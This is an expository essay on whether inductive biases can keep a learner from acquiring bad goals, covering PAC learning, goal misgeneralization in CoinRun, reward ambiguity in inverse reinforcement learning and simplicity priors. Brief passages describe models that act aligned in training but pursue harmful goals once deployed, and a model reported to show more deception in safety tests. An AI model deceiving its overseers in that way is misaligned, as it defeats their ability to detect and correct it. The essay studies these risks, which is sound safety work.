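# Inductive Biases and the Learnability of Reward Functions: Can a Learning Algorithm Be Unable to Acquire a Bad Goal?

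## What it would mean for a learner to be unable to acquire a goal

A machine learning algorithm receives a finite set of examples and returns a rule that also covers other cases. Many different rules fit the same examples. Inductive bias is whatever makes the algorithm return one of these rules rather than another. It comes from many sources, including the architecture of a neural network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, the order of the training data, and the way text is split into pieces before the network receives it. Some of what a system learns may amount to a goal, and there too the examples fit many possibilities and the bias determines which one the system learns. This raises the question of whether a learner's bias, or some limit on what it can represent or compute, could make it unable to acquire a particular bad goal.

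In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks a related question: which optimisers and architectures bias a learner most strongly toward helpful behaviour, and which toward deceptive behaviour? Its worst case is a model that behaves in training exactly as an aligned model would and pursues harmful goals once in use. A bias only makes a goal more or less likely, whereas an exclusion guarantees that the algorithm never outputs it. AISI comes closest to asking for an exclusion in discussing rewards that nobody can observe directly. It asks whether a learner can find upper and lower bounds on what humans care about that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions, even if the data cannot identify what humans care about. The subject gained some urgency in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved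 its model GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. The model had shown more deception in those tests than its predecessor, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### An agent, a coin and three things that people call its goal

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward function R gives a number to each transition, that is, to each triple of state, action and next state. The agent's score on a run is the discounted sum

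R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The running example will be CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin sits at the far right, with obstacles in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The reward function "get the coin" gives 1 on the transition in which the character touches the coin, and "go right" gives 1 on the transition in which the character first reaches the right-hand end. As long as the coin is at that end, both give their reward on the same transition. If the character needs 100 steps to get there and γ is 0.99, both give a score of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and if it dies on the way, both give 0. *CoinRun* (2023), a later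 study of the game, therefore treats the two functions as equivalent on the training levels.

People use the word "goal" for three different objects here, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The training reward is the signal that the training process uses to update the agent. In CoinRun, the agent receives this reward for getting the coin, which anyone can check by reading the game's code.

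Suppose instead that nobody had written a reward. An engineer might record a skilled player on the same levels and have an algorithm infer a reward function (a learned reward model) that explains the recordings. Both "get the coin" and "go right" explain the recordings perfectly, so the algorithm may well return the one the engineer did not intend.

The acquired goal is the objective that best predicts what the trained agent does in new situations. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin at the far right of a level could acquire the goal "get the coin" or the goal "go right". If the coin is moved to the middle, an agent with the first goal will collect it and an agent with the second will run past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents mostly ran past the coin, although their training reward had been correct throughout. A proof about the training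 reward therefore proves nothing about the acquired goal. Neither does a proof about the reward model, since an agent trained on a perfectly good reward model can still acquire a different goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws related distinctions. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select among systems. The mesa-objective is an objective that the trained system itself represents and searches with, if it searches at all. The behavioural objective is whatever an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The acquired goal is closest to the behavioural objective, which can be discussed without looking inside the network. However, Hubinger and colleagues point out that everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap. One can always write down a function that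 assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else. If that counted as a goal, "this learner cannot acquire goal G" would only be a claim about individual actions. The claim is interesting only for objectives that predict behaviour in new situations without listing it case by case. Some trained systems will have no such objective, and an agent that gets stuck on the first obstacle of a new level has shown a lack of skill, which is not evidence about its goal.

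### Why a learner needs a bias at all

A learning algorithm A maps a data set S to a hypothesis A(S), which is a function from inputs to outputs. The hypothesis class H is the set of functions that A can return. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, gives the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. One possible rule memorises every papaya tasted so far and predicts "not tasty" for all others. This rule makes no mistakes on the data, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, it is wrong about half of the new ones. The textbook's remedy is to fix a narrower class in advance, such as all rules of the form "tasty if colour and softness both fall within certain ranges", and choose the rule in it that best fits the data.

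Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "inductive bias" for this restriction of the class. AISI uses the term more broadly, for any preference that the training set-up introduces among functions that fit the data. A restriction excludes a function, whereas a preference only ranks it low.

The no-free-lunch theorem is the standard reason for thinking that a learner could not do without either, and a small example shows the idea. Suppose there are four inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of two. There are sixteen ways to label four inputs, and four of them agree with what the learner has seen. For each unseen input, two of those four give it a 1 and two give it a 0, so the data provide no reason to guess one label over the other.

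The general proof uses the same counting argument on a larger scale. Let C be a set of 2m equally likely inputs, and give the algorithm m examples, so that at least m inputs remain unseen. Pick an unseen input v and sort all 2²ᵐ labellings of C into pairs that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same prediction at v for both and is wrong for exactly one of them. Its average error at v over all labellings is therefore exactly 1/2, whatever the algorithm. Unseen inputs make up at least half of C, so the average error over C is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must give an average error of at least 1/4. In the textbook's version, for every algorithm and every number of examples m below half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly and on which the algorithm has an error of at least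 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For infinitely many possible inputs, Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 2*, gives a version in which the error can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, the error of random guessing.

An unbiased learner therefore offers no protection against bad goals. If it were trained only with coins on the right, it would have no grounds for choosing between "get the coin", "go right" and any arbitrary mixture of the two. More encouragingly, the theorem also guarantees that every algorithm, at a given amount of data, is unable to learn some targets. But it doesn't identify those targets or connect them with harm. Anyone who wants to use a learner's limitations for safety has to show, for that particular learner, that the goals people fear are among those it cannot learn.

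A goal can be unlearnable only for a particular learner. Even if one algorithm cannot learn a function f, another algorithm whose hypothesis class contains only f learns it without any data.

### How much data a biased learner needs

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the usual framework for studying how many examples a learner needs to find a good hypothesis in its class. A class H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, given m(ε, δ) independent examples from a distribution D, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose error on fresh inputs from D is at most ε. The same algorithm and the same function m must work for every accuracy ε, every failure probability δ, every input distribution D and every target function in H.

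Both tolerances are unavoidable. The definition has ε because an input that turns up much less often than once in m draws will probably be missing from the sample, so the learner cannot know its label. It has δ because the sample might, by bad luck, consist of the same example over and over.

For a finite class, and on the assumption that some member of it is exactly right, the sample size takes three lines to derive. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with m independent examples by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that even one of them fits all the data is at most |H|·e^(−εm). That is no more than δ as soon as

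m ≥ log(|H|/δ) / ε.

Because of the logarithm, even a very large class needs surprisingly few examples for its size. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. The natural logarithm of the size of that class is at most about 693 million, so an error of 1% takes roughly 69 billion examples. That number is large but finite, and the class includes nearly any predictor a person would want to write. Raising the confidence to 99% adds fewer than 500 examples.

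Counting hypotheses is no use when H is infinite. The right measure in that case is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis: the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Consider rules on a line that answer 1 to the left of some threshold and 0 from there on. They can give a single point either label. With two points, however, no threshold gives 0 to the left-hand point and 1 to the right-hand one, so the VC dimension is 1. For intervals on a line it is 2, and for upright rectangles in a plane it is 4. If the VC dimension is d, the number of examples that PAC learning requires lies between

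C₁·(d + log(1/δ)) / ε  and  C₂·(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on the class. (These bounds are for yes-or-no labels; similar results hold for predicting numbers, which is what a reward function does.) If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough, because for every m the class can label some set of 2m inputs in all possible ways, and the no-free-lunch count then goes through inside H.

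The VC dimension can exceed the number of adjustable parameters. The two are equal for thresholds, intervals and rectangles, but the textbook describes a family of rounded sine waves with a single parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension. A short description of a learner is therefore not evidence that its range is narrow.

PAC learnability helps less with goals than one might hope. A PAC guarantee covers only fresh inputs from the same distribution D that supplied the training data. In CoinRun, D contains only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and "go right" makes no errors on those levels. A learner could therefore satisfy the definition perfectly and still have acquired the wrong goal. Negative results are no easier to use. If a class is not PAC learnable, every algorithm fails on some target in it, but that target need not be the one anyone is worried about.

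### Five senses of "cannot learn"

People who say that a system could not learn some goal may mean any of several things, and different evidence would prove each one wrong.

The strictest claim is that the function is not representable, meaning that no setting of the learner's parameters computes it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines forever. Constant functions aside, this learner can never approximate a periodic function over all of time, even with more points, because its curves nearly always keep rising or falling beyond the data. Overturning such a result requires changing the learner, for instance with a new architecture, an extra input, or a later step that repeats the curve end to end. Learning theorists also sometimes let an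 algorithm for the class H return a function from a larger class, in which case a proof that H contains no bad goals gives little assurance that the algorithm won't return one. Even when the learner is confined to its class, it may come close to a function it cannot represent. Within the logged days, given enough points, the straight lines follow the periodic curve as closely as desired. A bad goal might likewise fall outside the hypothesis class while a close copy, good enough for every situation the system will ever meet, falls inside.

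A network may also be able to represent a function but always learn a different one that fits the data equally well. For example, it might always learn "go right" when the data fit both that and "get the coin". Different data are enough to change this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained on levels with coins scattered over the last fifth went after coins anywhere. A different optimiser might also change which function the network learns. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have made a safety argument of this kind, which AISafety.info relates. They argue that many neural networks favour functions that vary slowly with their input, whereas a system that behaves well in training and turns on people afterwards would have to change its behaviour abruptly. But nobody has a clear way to tell whether something as high-level as betrayal counts as slow or fast variation in the relevant sense.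 Even if it counts as fast, the argument is about what a network does by default, and it would no longer apply if the training data rewarded the abrupt change.

The learner would eventually settle on some targets, but only after more examples than anyone will supply. The lower bound above makes this precise for a whole class of targets. If there are too few examples for the class's VC dimension, any algorithm will fail to learn some target in it. The bound no longer rules out learning the target if there is enough data, or if the class is narrow enough and still contains the target, which earlier training on related material might achieve. The bound also concerns only the hardest target in the class, and a bad goal could easily be one of the simple ones.

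Computation is a separate obstacle. Those 69 billion examples are enough to determine a good program of a billion bits, but finding it by trial and error would mean testing roughly 2 to the power of a billion candidates. Valiant's original definition required the algorithm to finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David deliberately treat the number of examples and the computing time separately. A faster algorithm or a starting point already close to the answer can remove a computational obstacle.

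Finally, the update rule may never reinforce the goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent changes in response to rewards for what it has done, so training gives no support to an objective that would be rewarded only in states the agent never visits. However, training can reinforce a goal that the training reward omits. CoinRun's code gives no reward for reaching the right-hand end, but every update that strengthened coin-collecting also strengthened going right, because the two were the same behaviour in training. The claim that a learner cannot acquire a goal for this reason therefore holds only if the updates reinforce nothing that the goal would have the agent do. It could fail if the agent explored more widely, if the update rule changed, or if the network had already picked up the goal before reinforcement learning began.

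### What a guarantee has to cover

Write B for the set of bad goals. The full guarantee is

for every data set S, A(S) is not in B.

If training involves chance, the statement also has to hold for every random seed. The weaker guarantee is

if S consists of m examples from the intended distribution D, then A(S) is not in B with probability at least 1 − δ.

Only the full guarantee covers data that an attacker has written or data with systematic labeling mistakes. The weaker guarantee applies only to data from D, and even there it may be too weak. AISI raises this worry about methods that secure honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, because in some settings a single error could do large-scale harm.

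PAC learning falls between the two. It requires the sample size to be chosen before the distribution, so one number m(ε, δ) must work for every distribution D. This order of quantifiers matters because if m could depend on D, a learner that is not given D could not determine when it had enough samples.

If a bad goal is the only best fit in the hypothesis class for some data set, an algorithm that always returns a best fit will return that goal. An algorithm with the full guarantee must therefore sometimes return a function that fits its data worse than another one available to it. A preference that only breaks ties between equally good fits keeps the learner out of B only if, whenever a bad goal fits the data best, some harmless goal fits equally well.

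The set B has to contain every function that acts enough like a bad goal in the situations that matter. A guarantee that excluded only the bad goal itself would still allow a function that differs from it on one input in a billion. Someone has to decide what "enough" means before there is anything to prove.

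## Reward functions that the data cannot tell apart

Recordings from levels with the coin elsewhere would settle whether a CoinRun player's goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Other ambiguities remain no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data, and they analyse this for expert demonstrations and for comparisons between runs. Some short proofs limit how reliably even a well-chosen inductive bias can pick the right reward function.

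### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind a policy, given either the policy itself or recordings of someone following it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds a policy that scores well. Engineers use IRL for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and biologists have used it to study animals.

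An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) study the three most common ones in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The optimality model assumes that the person takes only the best actions. Boltzmann rationality assumes that the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted score from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. Maximal causal entropy assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in their actions.

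A person in a state S has two options. "Left" ends the run with a reward of 1. "Right" leads to a state M with no reward, and the only action there ends the run with a reward of 1.5. If γ is 0.9, "right" is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so an optimal person always goes right. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes right about 59% of the time.

The mistakes help the observer work out the rewards. Suppose the observer already knows every reward except the final one at M. From the optimal person, the observer learns only that this reward exceeds 1.11, the value above which "right" is the better choice. From the 59%, the observer can calculate that "right" is worth exactly 0.35 more than "left", and therefore that the reward at M is 1.5. In practice the observer doesn't know the other rewards either, so infinitely many reward functions fit even the exact percentage.

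### Potential shaping

Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping turns a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Nearly all the added terms cancel over a run. The step into a state s′ at time t adds γᵗ·γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts the same amount, γᵗ⁺¹·Φ(s′). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No action can change that term, so every policy's score from s₀ shifts by the same constant.

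If Φ(M) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else in the example, the step from S to M has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step out of M has a reward of 1.5 − 10 = −8.5. "Right" is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 8.5 = 1.35.

| | Original function | Shaped function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "left" | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for "right", into M | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for leaving M | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| Value of "right" at γ = 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
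| Value of "right" at γ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.75 |

Someone who loves arriving at M and hates leaving it would therefore act exactly like someone who only cares about how the run ends. Asking people to compare runs that start at S doesn't distinguish the two functions either, since both give each such run the same score. Comparing runs with different starting points would distinguish them, because starting at M is worth 1.5 under the original function, more than any run from S, but −8.5 under the shaped one.

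Changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes also leaves behaviour unchanged if their average, weighted by probability, stays the same. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. They prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and that the same holds for maximal causal entropy policies.

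This ambiguity does no harm if the environment where the person acted stays the same, because neither transformation changes how a reward function ranks policies there. Any function that fits the data then ranks them correctly, assuming unlimited data, a correct behavioural model, and that the person can reach every state. The optimality model leaves more ambiguity because it determines the best policies but usually not the ranking of the others, so the observer cannot tell whether an option the person never took was slightly worse or disastrous.

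### When the discount factor changes

If we keep both sets of rewards from the table but lower γ to 0.5, "right" is worth 0.75 under the original function, so "left" is better. Under the shaped function, "right" is worth 9 − 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.75, which makes it much better than "left". An algorithm that had learned the shaped function would therefore identify the correct action for patient agents but not for impatient ones.

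The cancellation fails because the shaping used the old discount factor. If the old factor is γ₁ and the new one γ₂, every visit to a state s′ after the start leaves behind

(γ₁ − γ₂)·Φ(s′),

discounted to the time of the step into s′. In the example that is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is the gap between 0.75 and 4.75. A small difference between the discount factors does not make this harmless, since Φ can be as large as one likes. With Φ(M) = −40, the shaped function still agrees with the original at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89 it makes "right" worth 0.935, less than "left", while the original makes it worth 1.335.

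To state the general result, Skalse and Abate need a measure of how different two reward functions are. The L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences across transitions, does not reliably show whether two functions rank policies similarly, as *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains. The original and shaped functions above are more than 13 apart but rank all policies identically at γ = 0.9. Multiplying the original function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are less than 0.004 apart but rank policies in opposite orders.

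Skalse and Abate's alternative, the STARC distance, first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, then rescales what is left to length 1, and finally takes half the L2 distance. A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that the rankings are reversed. Write J₁(π) for the expected score of policy π under the true reward function R₁. If a learned function R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

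J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant for the environment. A small STARC distance therefore limits regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available one.

By this measure, changing the discount factor is about as bad as it could be. For every true reward function, the set of functions that fit the same behaviour includes pairs whose distance under the new discount factor is arbitrarily close to 1, as long as the person's actions affect where they end up. The same holds if the transition probabilities change, even slightly and in a single state.

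More varied data can remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if people maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant. In the example, someone with the original reward function would mostly go left at γ = 0.5, and seeing this would rule out the shaped function. But it is not obvious how an engineer would get a person to demonstrate the same task with a different degree of patience.

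### Why no bias is right for every possible person

In an appendix, Skalse and Abate consider whether a better inductive bias would be enough when more data are not available, and their answer is mostly negative.

Let f be the process that turns a reward function into data, such as the Boltzmann-rational policy at γ = 0.9. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the learned reward function, such as the best policy at γ = 0.5. The application g tolerates the ambiguity of f if

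f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. An inductive bias is a map I that takes each possible data set x to a reward function that fits it, so that f(I(x)) = x. With this bias, the application gives the right result for a true reward function R* if g(I(f(R*))) = g(R*). Their Theorem 77 says that a bias achieves this for every R* if and only if g tolerates the ambiguity of f. Since I does not appear in the condition for tolerance, either every bias works or none does.

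To prove this, first suppose g tolerates the ambiguity. The learner returns I(f(R*)), which produces the same data as R*, so by tolerance it also gives the same result under g. Conversely, suppose the bias works for every true reward function, and let R₁ and R₂ produce the same data x. The learner returns I(x) in both cases. Since the bias works for both, g(R₁) = g(I(x)) = g(R₂).

In the example, the original and shaped functions produce the same data but have different optimal actions at γ = 0.5, so whatever the learner returns is wrong for one of them. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on the same observation, with labellings in place of reward functions. A learner that accepts a worse fit to the data for simplicity or caution has the same problem, because the converse part of the proof does not use the assumption that I(x) fits.

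So far the learner's behavioural model has been correct. Now suppose that the learner assumes f but the person behaves according to some other process h. Call two reward functions equivalent if they have, say, the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate call f robust if f(R₁) = h(R₂) always makes R₁ and R₂ equivalent, provided that f's own ambiguity is harmless and f can explain any data that h produces. By Theorem 79, bias makes no difference here either. If f is robust, any function that fits the person's behaviour is equivalent to the true one, so the choice among them doesn't matter. Conversely, suppose that some bias succeeds for every true reward function, whether the data come from f or from h, and that f(R₁) = h(R₂) = x. The learner returns I(x) either way, so I(x) must be equivalent to R₁, in case the data came from f, and to R₂, in case they came from h. R₁ and R₂ are therefore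 equivalent.

Robustness to misspecification is rare. If "equivalent" means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β. If it means only that they have the same optimal policies, the model is robust to any behaviour in which a person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The optimality model is not robust to any error under either definition, and none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. This last result is a problem because, as Skalse and Abate (2023) remark in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely establish afterwards which one a person used.

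Suppose the person in the example has the original reward function and β = 1, but γ = 0.5. They go right about 44% of the time. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.9, and is given the other two rewards, infers that the reward for leaving M is about 0.83 instead of 1.5, because it attributes the effect of heavier discounting to a smaller reward.

Bias makes slightly more difference if the standard is a small distance from the true reward function. Let δ be the diameter of an ambiguous set, meaning the largest distance between two functions in it, say R₁ and R₂. By the triangle inequality, any learned function R_H satisfies

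δ = d(R₁, R₂) ≤ d(R₁, R_H) + d(R_H, R₂).

At least one of the distances on the right is therefore δ/2 or more. A learner that picks from the middle of the set might be off by only δ/2, while one that picks from the edge could be off by δ. Skalse and Abate conclude that inductive bias could matter when the diameter is small but not zero. In most of the cases they analyse, the diameter is either zero or very large.

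When the discount factor changes, δ is 1, and even the factor of two is useless. Only functions that give every policy the same score are at a STARC distance of 1/2 from both of two opposite rankings. Any function that ranks some policies above others is at least 0.7 from one of those rankings.

### What a bias can still do

These theorems are weaker than they sound, because they require success for every possible true reward function, including many that no person has. If nobody is delighted to enter M and equally upset to leave it, a learner that always returns the original function instead of the shaped one makes no mistakes that matter.

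The theorems also concern finding the right reward function, which is a different task from avoiding a particular wrong one. A bias can exclude the shaped function without fitting the data any worse, because the original function always fits equally well. However, the learner will then be wrong about anyone who has the excluded preferences. That may be acceptable for preferences that nobody should act on, but the designer must be able to specify them in advance.

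Skalse and Abate describe two ways around their negative results, one of which uses probabilities. Suppose the true reward function lies in some set of likely functions with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now a probability rather than a diameter. Suppose also that the learner returns a member of that set whenever one fits the data, and that the behavioural model is robust within the set. Skalse and Abate show in the 2023 paper that the learned function is then equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Their example is a set of sparse reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere. The later paper adds functions of low complexity, which raises the question of what a preference for simple explanations favours.

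The guarantee requires robustness within the set, which means that the data leave no harmful ambiguity among the likely functions. The bias then only has to keep the learner inside the set. The guarantee also requires knowing 1 − δ, the probability that a person has a likely reward function. It does not cover people whose reward functions lie outside the set. If a likely function happens to fit their behaviour, the learner returns it, and the data contain no evidence of the mistake.

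The other way is to be certain that the true and the learned reward function both belong to the same restricted set. Theorem 77 is an obstacle to restricting only the learned function. Restricting only the true one does not help when the discount factor or the transition probabilities change, because in those cases every true reward function, however ordinary, has badly wrong alternatives that fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that restricting both can remove the problem. If rewards may depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, reward can no longer be shifted between X and Y, and the theorems about changed transition probabilities no longer apply.

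They make a similar point about the discount factor. If each function in the set rewards only a single transition, the theorems about a changed discount no longer apply because, according to the 2023 paper, the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. That is true when actions have deterministic outcomes, but an agent choosing between a quick gamble on the reward and a slow, sure route to it would still have to take the discount into account.

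Allowing rewards only at the end of a run may not be enough to identify the reward function. This restriction excludes the shaped function with its reward of 9 for entering M. But if Φ(S) = 0.9 and Φ(M) = 1, the reward for "left" becomes 0.1, the reward for entering M stays at 0, and the reward for leaving M becomes 0.5. This function also gives rewards only at the end, and at γ = 0.9 it makes "right" better than "left" by the same 0.35. At γ = 0.5, "right" is worth 0.25 and "left" 0.1, so the two functions again rank the actions differently.

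Fixing the overall size of the rewards fails for a different reason. A tiny preference for "right" and a tiny preference for "left" produce nearly the same Boltzmann policy, close to 50% each, so a slight error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inference. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring every reward function to have a certain L2 length doesn't rule out such faint preferences, because one can add the same large shaping term to both functions. This gives both the required length and leaves their preferences as faint and as opposed as before.

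Restricting the set of possible reward functions can let the data tell them apart, but the result is guaranteed to be correct only if the set contains the person's real reward function. A narrower set is more likely to exclude it.

### Low average error and high regret

Real reward models do not fit their data perfectly. Developers usually check that the average error is low on new examples from the same source, which is the kind of guarantee that PAC learning offers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, concludes that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

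Adding one action to the example shows why. The new action, "jump", is available at S and ends the run with a true reward of −5. Suppose that one run in a thousand in the data contains a jump, and that the reward model gives it +5 but is right about everything else. The error is 10 on each run with a jump, so it averages only 0.01 per run. However, an agent that maximises the learned reward at γ = 0.9 will always jump, since the best alternative earns only 1.35. Its true return is −5, so its regret is 6.35, the largest possible here.

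The average error in the test depends on how often the demonstrators jumped. An agent optimising the learned reward chooses its own actions and favours those the model overrates. For any fixed average error above zero, one can construct such a case by making the overrated action rare enough in the demonstrations.

What prevents this is an error that is low compared with the rarest transition. Suppose that every transition the agent could make has a probability of at least p in the data, and that the average error per transition is ε. The error on any single transition is then at most ε/p, because a larger one would push the average above ε by itself. Discounted over a whole run, a policy's score is off by at most ε/(p(1 − γ)). The agent might overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best policy by as much again, so

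regret ≤ 2ε / (p(1 − γ)).

With enough data of the right kind, ε falls and the bound becomes useful, but ε must be very small. If γ is 0.9 and the rarest transition makes up one in a thousand, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.000005. In CoinRun, the recordings contain no levels with the coin in the middle, so p is zero for those levels and the bound does not limit regret on them.

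Developers often add a penalty for departing from the behaviour that produced the data, usually a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy at S then takes each action with a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value under the learned reward. Suppose the demonstrators went left half the time, jumped once in a thousand runs and otherwise went right. The agent then jumps about 4% of the time with λ = 1 and about 66% with λ = 0.5. A strong enough penalty keeps the jump rare, but it also keeps the agent close to the demonstrators where the reward model correctly favours a different action.

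## What a preference for simple explanations rules out

Some reward functions that fit the same behaviour take much longer to describe than others. In the example with "left" and "right", the description of the shaped function includes everything in the description of the original, plus a list of potentials. A learner that favours short descriptions would therefore return the original, and one might hope that the same preference would steer it away from strange or harmful goals in general.

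### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis h, before any data arrive, a weight proportional to

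2^(−K(h)).

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the ratio of their weights doesn't change, so the shorter one keeps the larger weight. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation.

If the potential Φ(M) is a number with a thousand random digits, writing it down takes about 3,300 bits, so the shaped function's weight is smaller than the original's by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰. That weight is still positive, as it is for every reward function that some program computes, so a simplicity prior excludes none of these functions.

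A designer could exclude complicated functions altogether by allowing only those with K below some limit. That would rule out every complicated goal, good or bad, but many of the goals that worry people are simple. In CoinRun, "go right" needs only the character's position, whereas "get the coin" also needs the coin's. A limit that separated the two would probably allow "go right" and exclude "get the coin", the intended goal.

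The value of K also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the values differ by at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. That length is the same for all objects, but it can be very large. For any goal, one could design a language that describes it in one bit. No program can compute K for every input, so practical methods have to approximate it.

### Telling what people want from what they get wrong

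The learners in the previous section start from a behavioural model, such as Boltzmann rationality. People depart systematically from such models, so one might want the learner to infer the model too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a simplicity prior makes this possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

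Suppose a CoinRun player usually reaches the coin but jumps too late at wide gaps and sometimes dies. Most people would say the player wants the coin and misjudges wide gaps. Several other combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it produce exactly the same button presses.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Competent, but late at wide gaps | 1 for the coin |
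| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
| Reversed | Applies the sensible planner to the negative of its input | −1 for the coin |

Under the greedy explanation, the player makes no mistakes, so it dies in the gaps on purpose. Under the reversed explanation, the player hates the coin but is very bad at avoiding it. An assistant that accepted this explanation would try to keep the player away from the coin.

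To see why the three explanations in the middle are simple, let (p, R) be the shortest pair that explains π, with length K_min. A program for the indifferent pair can begin with the program for (p, R), apply p to R to obtain π, and then add the instructions "return this policy whatever the reward" and "the reward is zero". The added instructions have a fixed length c, however complicated the person is. Therefore

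K(indifferent pair) ≤ K_min + c.

The greedy pair's added instructions compare each action with the one π takes and run a loop to find the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. All three are therefore within a small constant of the shortest explanation in any language that can express these basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer. It has to include the strength of each bias, for example why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on choices that the behaviour doesn't determine, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

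Changing what has to be simple does not help much. A preference for simple reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and a preference for simple planners favours the greedy pair. If the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can meet that requirement.

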